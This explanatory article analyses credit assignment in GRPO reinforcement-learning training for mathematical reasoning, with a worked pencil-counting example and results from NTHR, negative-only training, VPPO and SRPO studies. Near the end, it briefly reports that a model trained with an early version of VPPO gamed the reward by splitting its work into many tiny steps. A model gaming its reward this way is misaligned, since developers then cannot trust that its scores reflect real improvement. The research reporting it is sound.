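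### One coefficient per answer

A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers. In mathematics, a right final answer typically earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward $\bar r$ from each answer's reward $r_i$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $s$. The result is the answer's advantage:

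$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}.$$

Every token of the answer gets this advantage as its coefficient. Up to a constant factor, the update moves the parameters in the direction

$$\sum_i A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}).$$

(The full method also limits how far probabilities can move before the model writes new answers, and often adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model.)

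*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) derives the coefficient for a group in which a share $q$ of the answers is right. It is $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ in a right answer and $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$ in a wrong one. For a group of eight, this gives the following values.

| Right answers | Coefficient in a right answer | Coefficient in a wrong answer |
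|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

GRPO's coefficient depends only on the rewards, so differences in style can't shrink it as they can under DPO. A wrong answer gets its largest penalty when the model usually solves the problem.

The original GRPO loss also divides each answer's contribution by its length, so, as in SimPO, a wrong number in a long solution has a smaller coefficient than one in a short solution. Many current implementations divide by the total number of tokens in the group instead, which removes this difference.

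### Eight solutions to the pencil problem

Suppose the model writes eight solutions to the pencil problem. Five begin "Each of the 17 boxes holds 24 pencils, so the school has 17 × 24 =". Three of these continue with 408 and two with 418. The other three solutions read "Ten boxes hold 240 pencils and seven more hold 168, which makes 408." Six solutions are right, so the coefficient is 0.58 for each right solution and −1.73 for each wrong one. The table shows the sum of the coefficients for each stretch of text.

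| Text | Solutions | Mean reward | Total coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Each of the 17 boxes … 17 × 24 =" | 5 | 0.6 | −1.73 |
| 408 and the words after it | 3 | 1.0 | +1.73 |
| 418 and the words after it | 2 | 0.0 | −3.46 |
| "Ten boxes hold 240 pencils …" | 3 | 1.0 | +1.73 |

If, after "17 × 24 =", the model gives 408 a probability of 0.6 and 418 a probability of 0.4, the update raises the logit of 408 by 2.77 units and lowers the logit of 418 by the same amount.

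In a fixed DPO pair of a 418 solution and a "Ten boxes" solution, nothing offsets the penalty on the opening or directly raises the probability of 408 after "17 × 24 =". In the group, three right solutions share this text with the two wrong ones, so they cancel half of the penalty on the opening and provide the right number where the error occurs. Repeated sampling has produced something close to a minimal pair without anyone editing a solution.

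Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove a general version of this. If the loss divides by the group's total number of tokens and training makes one update per batch, GRPO is equivalent to a method that rewards each stretch of text separately. The reward for a stretch is the mean reward of the answers that share the text up to that point. The opening has a reward of 0.6, below the group's mean of 0.75, so it loses probability although nothing in it is wrong. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of 6 and 36 answers and report that answers in a group very often shared text in this way.

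Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, where they call GRPO's credit assignment a failure because filler and the decisive step receive the same advantage. Tokens within one answer do receive the same advantage, but their totals across the group can still differ where several answers overlap. In the clearest case, a group has two solutions that are identical until one has "5·3=15" and the other "5+3=8". As *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) points out, the signal on their shared opening cancels exactly, so the reward acts only on the part that differs.

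Larger groups make such overlaps more likely, but they add less information than their size suggests. When Mishra and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on GSM8K, the gradients from the answers in a group lay mostly along about two directions, whether the group had two, four or eight answers. *SALT* (2026) also found that the number of independent signals levelled off as groups grew. Two directions would be enough for the pencil example, one for the choice of route and one for the product. A group whose wrong answers contain several unrelated slips would need more.

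### Correct text is spared only on average

In the table, "pencils in all" after 418 has the same negative coefficient as 418 itself. Over many samples, however, most of this penalty cancels. Let $q$ now be the model's chance of reaching a right answer from the text so far, and $q_v$ its chance once it has written token $v$. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, the average push on the logit of $v$ is proportional to

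$$p_v\,(q_v - q).$$

Once the model has written 418, the answer will be wrong whatever follows. For the next word, $q_v$ and $q$ are therefore both zero, and so is the average push. Suppose "pencils" has a probability of 0.9 at this point. Nine times in ten, the model writes it, and the penalty lowers its logit by 0.1 units. One time in ten, the model writes something else, and the penalty on that word raises the logit of "pencils" by 0.9 units, which offsets the nine decreases.

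DPO on a fixed dataset has no such balance, because a rejected response that contains "pencils" contains it every time training returns to the pair. GRPO achieves the balance only over many samples. In the group above, both wrong solutions contain "pencils", so the update from that group penalises the word.

### The model rarely samples the correction to a confident error

By the same formula, GRPO corrects a wrong token only weakly when the model almost always picks it. If 408 has a probability of 0.84 and 418 a probability of 0.11, the average push on the logit of 418 is −0.11 × 0.84, or about −0.09. If 418 has a probability of 0.99 and 408 a probability of 0.001, the average push is only about −0.001.

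In the second case, if every solution takes the direct route, only 0.8% of groups of eight will contain 408. In nearly all the others, every answer is wrong and all the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. When 408 does appear, its coefficient is 2.65 and the push on both numbers is strong, as in a minimal pair. But a developer can include 408 in every preference pair, whereas GRPO can reinforce it only when the model generates it. For confident errors, GRPO is therefore likely to be weaker than DPO trained on well-made minimal pairs.

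Suppose instead that the model takes the "Ten boxes" route six times and gets the right answer, and twice multiplies directly and writes 418, again with a probability of 0.99. GRPO can now learn from a mix of right and wrong answers, but 408 never appears after "17 × 24 =". The two penalties on 418 add up to a gradient norm of only 0.07, because the norm for a rejected token is $2(1-p)$ times its coefficient. At the first word, where the model chooses between "Ten" and "Each", the norm is 6.9, about a hundred times as large. The model learns to avoid direct multiplication, but 418 remains almost as likely after "17 × 24 =". Its score on this problem improves, but it could make the same mistake on a problem that requires direct multiplication.

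### Do the right answers lose probability?

Deng and colleagues tested whether GRPO causes likelihood displacement, as DPO often does. They used questions that a model answered correctly in some of eight attempts and incorrectly in others. For each question, they started from the original model, made a single GRPO update and measured how much the log-probability of the right answers changed.

Deng and colleagues found that training made the right answers to many questions less likely in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and only slightly more likely in two small Qwen models. They call this lazy likelihood displacement. When they removed the penalty on wrong answers, the likelihood of the right answers to many of these questions rose several times as much. Removing it had the opposite effect on some questions, so the penalty can also help right answers.

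The smallest gains occurred when the wrong answers were almost correct or had the right result in the wrong format. This is evidence that penalising small errors also penalises correct text. It also shows that using fresh answers from the current model doesn't prevent the problem, although some of the harm from single groups may average out over a full run. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) analyses the same effect in models that use search tools, and finds that it grows when wrong answers are improbable or resemble right ones.

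In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, the task is to count the numbers below 30 that are both prime and odd. The wrong answer lists the odd numbers only up to 27, so it misses 29 and counts eight instead of nine. GRPO penalises the entire answer, including its correct list of primes.

Their remedy, NTHR, scores each token in a wrong answer by how much penalising it is likely to harm the right ones. With $h^-$ for the hidden state from which the model predicts the token, and $h^+_{i,k}$ for the hidden state at position $k$ of the right answer $i$, the score is

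$$\sum_i \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\; h^+_{i,k} \cdot h^-.$$

The factor $\alpha_{i,k}$ measures how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two positions. The method multiplies the penalty by a number below one for tokens that score above a threshold, which comes from the average influence that right answers have on one another. In the example, correct tokens such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" scored high.

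In the pencil problem, NTHR would probably leave the penalty on 418 in place. If we take $\alpha$ to be the dot product of the two logit gradients, comparing 418 with 408 after the same text gives about −0.23 at the probabilities used above, which lowers the score of 418. A "24" that appears in both solutions gives a positive value, so its penalty is more likely to be reduced. Like GAW-PO, NTHR reduces the penalty on correct text but never raises the penalty on the error.

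In the one-update test, NTHR improved the change in log-probability for every question, while sparing the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped only a little. Deng and colleagues then trained five models fully and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Average of 5 tests: GRPO | NTHR | MATH500: GRPO | NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.7 | 12.7 | 33.8 | 36.6 |
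| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 28.5 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 41.1 | 41.9 | 71.8 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, harder training problems | 37.8 | 39.6 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33.9 | 36.3 | 66.6 | 65.6 |

All the average scores rose, by 0.8 to 2.4 points, but the gains came from the two smallest tests, AIME24 and AMC, where one problem is worth 3.3 and 2.5 points respectively. Over the five runs, the mean score on the other three tests fell by 0.1 points. So the evidence that NTHR protects right answers is much better than the evidence that it improves accuracy. Neither result shows how far the wrong token's own probability fell.

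### Training on wrong answers alone

Training on wrong answers alone should fail if penalising a whole answer did little to correct errors or mainly damaged correct text. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, using the 7,500 training problems in MATH. Their model wrote eight answers per problem, and they updated it using only the wrong ones. The table shows the share of MATH test problems that Qwen2.5-Math 7B solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts.

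| Training | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |
| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 |

Penalising wrong answers raised accuracy by 12.5 points, nearly as much as GRPO, even though the loss included no right answers and nobody marked where the errors were. With Qwen3 4B, training only on wrong answers reached 94.0% in one attempt, compared with 93.9% for GRPO.

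The chances of a right and a wrong answer add up to one, so lowering one raises the other. With unlimited samples, rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones would therefore have the same gradient. The differences in the table must come from finite samples and the details of the updates. Rewarding a right answer favours the solution the model happened to write, at the expense of other correct ones. Penalising a wrong answer preserves variety because it spreads the lost probability over all the alternatives in proportion to their probabilities.

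This works well for small errors if the right token is already the main alternative, as 408 is when its probability is 0.84. The untrained model could solve almost every MATH problem within 256 attempts, so it could usually produce the right continuation. Zhu and colleagues regard the small gradient on confident tokens as an advantage because it protects grammar and other basic knowledge in wrong answers, but it also protects confident errors, as it does under DPO.

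Deng and colleagues also found the penalty useful. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B on right answers only, its average score was 1.3 points lower than with GRPO.

### Penalising from the first wrong step

GRPO also has a version with a reward for each step. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), each token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised rewards from the steps that follow, so a bad step also lowers the advantage of the correct text before it. Two studies from 2026 use methods meant to avoid penalising that text.

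Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, found that 88% of 3,000 wrong answers contained at least one correct step before the first error. On average, these correct steps made up 34% of the answer. To show that the steps are worth keeping, the researchers had a model continue from them. At least one continuation succeeded on 8 of 30 competition problems where all 32 of the model's original attempts had failed. The extra attempts may explain some of these successes.

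The VPPO method uses a separate 7-billion-parameter model to score each step and treats the first step scoring below 0.8 as the error. Tokens before the error get a reward of 0.5, and tokens from the error onwards get a reward of 0. The method then subtracts the group's mean, without dividing by the standard deviation.

Suppose six of eight answers are right and the two wrong ones first go wrong halfway through. Without the division, GRPO would give every token of a wrong answer a coefficient of −0.75. VPPO gives −0.31 before the error and −0.81 after it, so it mainly reduces the penalty on the correct steps and hardly changes the penalty on the error. For a more capable model, Liu and colleagues found that setting negative coefficients on the correct steps to zero worked better.

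If all eight answers are wrong in this way, GRPO gives no training signal, but VPPO gives the correct steps +0.25 and the rest −0.25. VPPO can therefore penalise an error that the model makes every time, although the gradient on a single confident token is still tiny.

| Average of 8 mathematics tests | Qwen3 4B Base | Qwen3 8B Base | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| Step scores averaged into the answer's reward | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
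| Share of correct steps added to the answer's reward | 32.4 | 35.0 | 43.1 |
| VPPO | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

The two methods in the middle rows also use information about individual steps, but they combine it into one score for the whole answer. They did worse than GRPO in five of six comparisons, while VPPO gained 1.4 to 1.9 points. Locating the error seems to help mainly when the coefficients change at that point.

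VPPO depends on the steps the model marks out. In an early version, the model learned to split its work into many tiny steps, which moved more text before the first error and earned more reward. Liu and colleagues largely stopped this by withholding the reward from the last part of the correct text.

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SRPO, a method that uses no separate scoring model. The model being trained finds the first wrong step in one of its own failed solutions and writes a group of new continuations from just before it. Training leaves the shared opening out of the loss and compares only the continuations. SRPO is the group version of Step-DPO, with new continuations in place of a fixed pair.

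SRPO did better than GRPO on a set of ten reasoning benchmarks and learned two to three times as fast on LiveCodeBench. It also beat a version that restarts from a random step of the failed solution. The second comparison is more informative because both versions generate extra continuations and differ only in where they restart.

The benefit of restarting depends on finding the error, because continuations from an opening without mistakes succeeded almost twice as often as those from an opening that already contained one. A restart after "17 × 24 = 418" leaves the wrong product in every continuation, while a restart before that step lets the model try the multiplication again or choose the "Ten boxes" route. Since the model gives 418 a probability of 0.99, it is more likely to reach a right answer by the "Ten boxes" route, and training may again fail to correct the wrong product.
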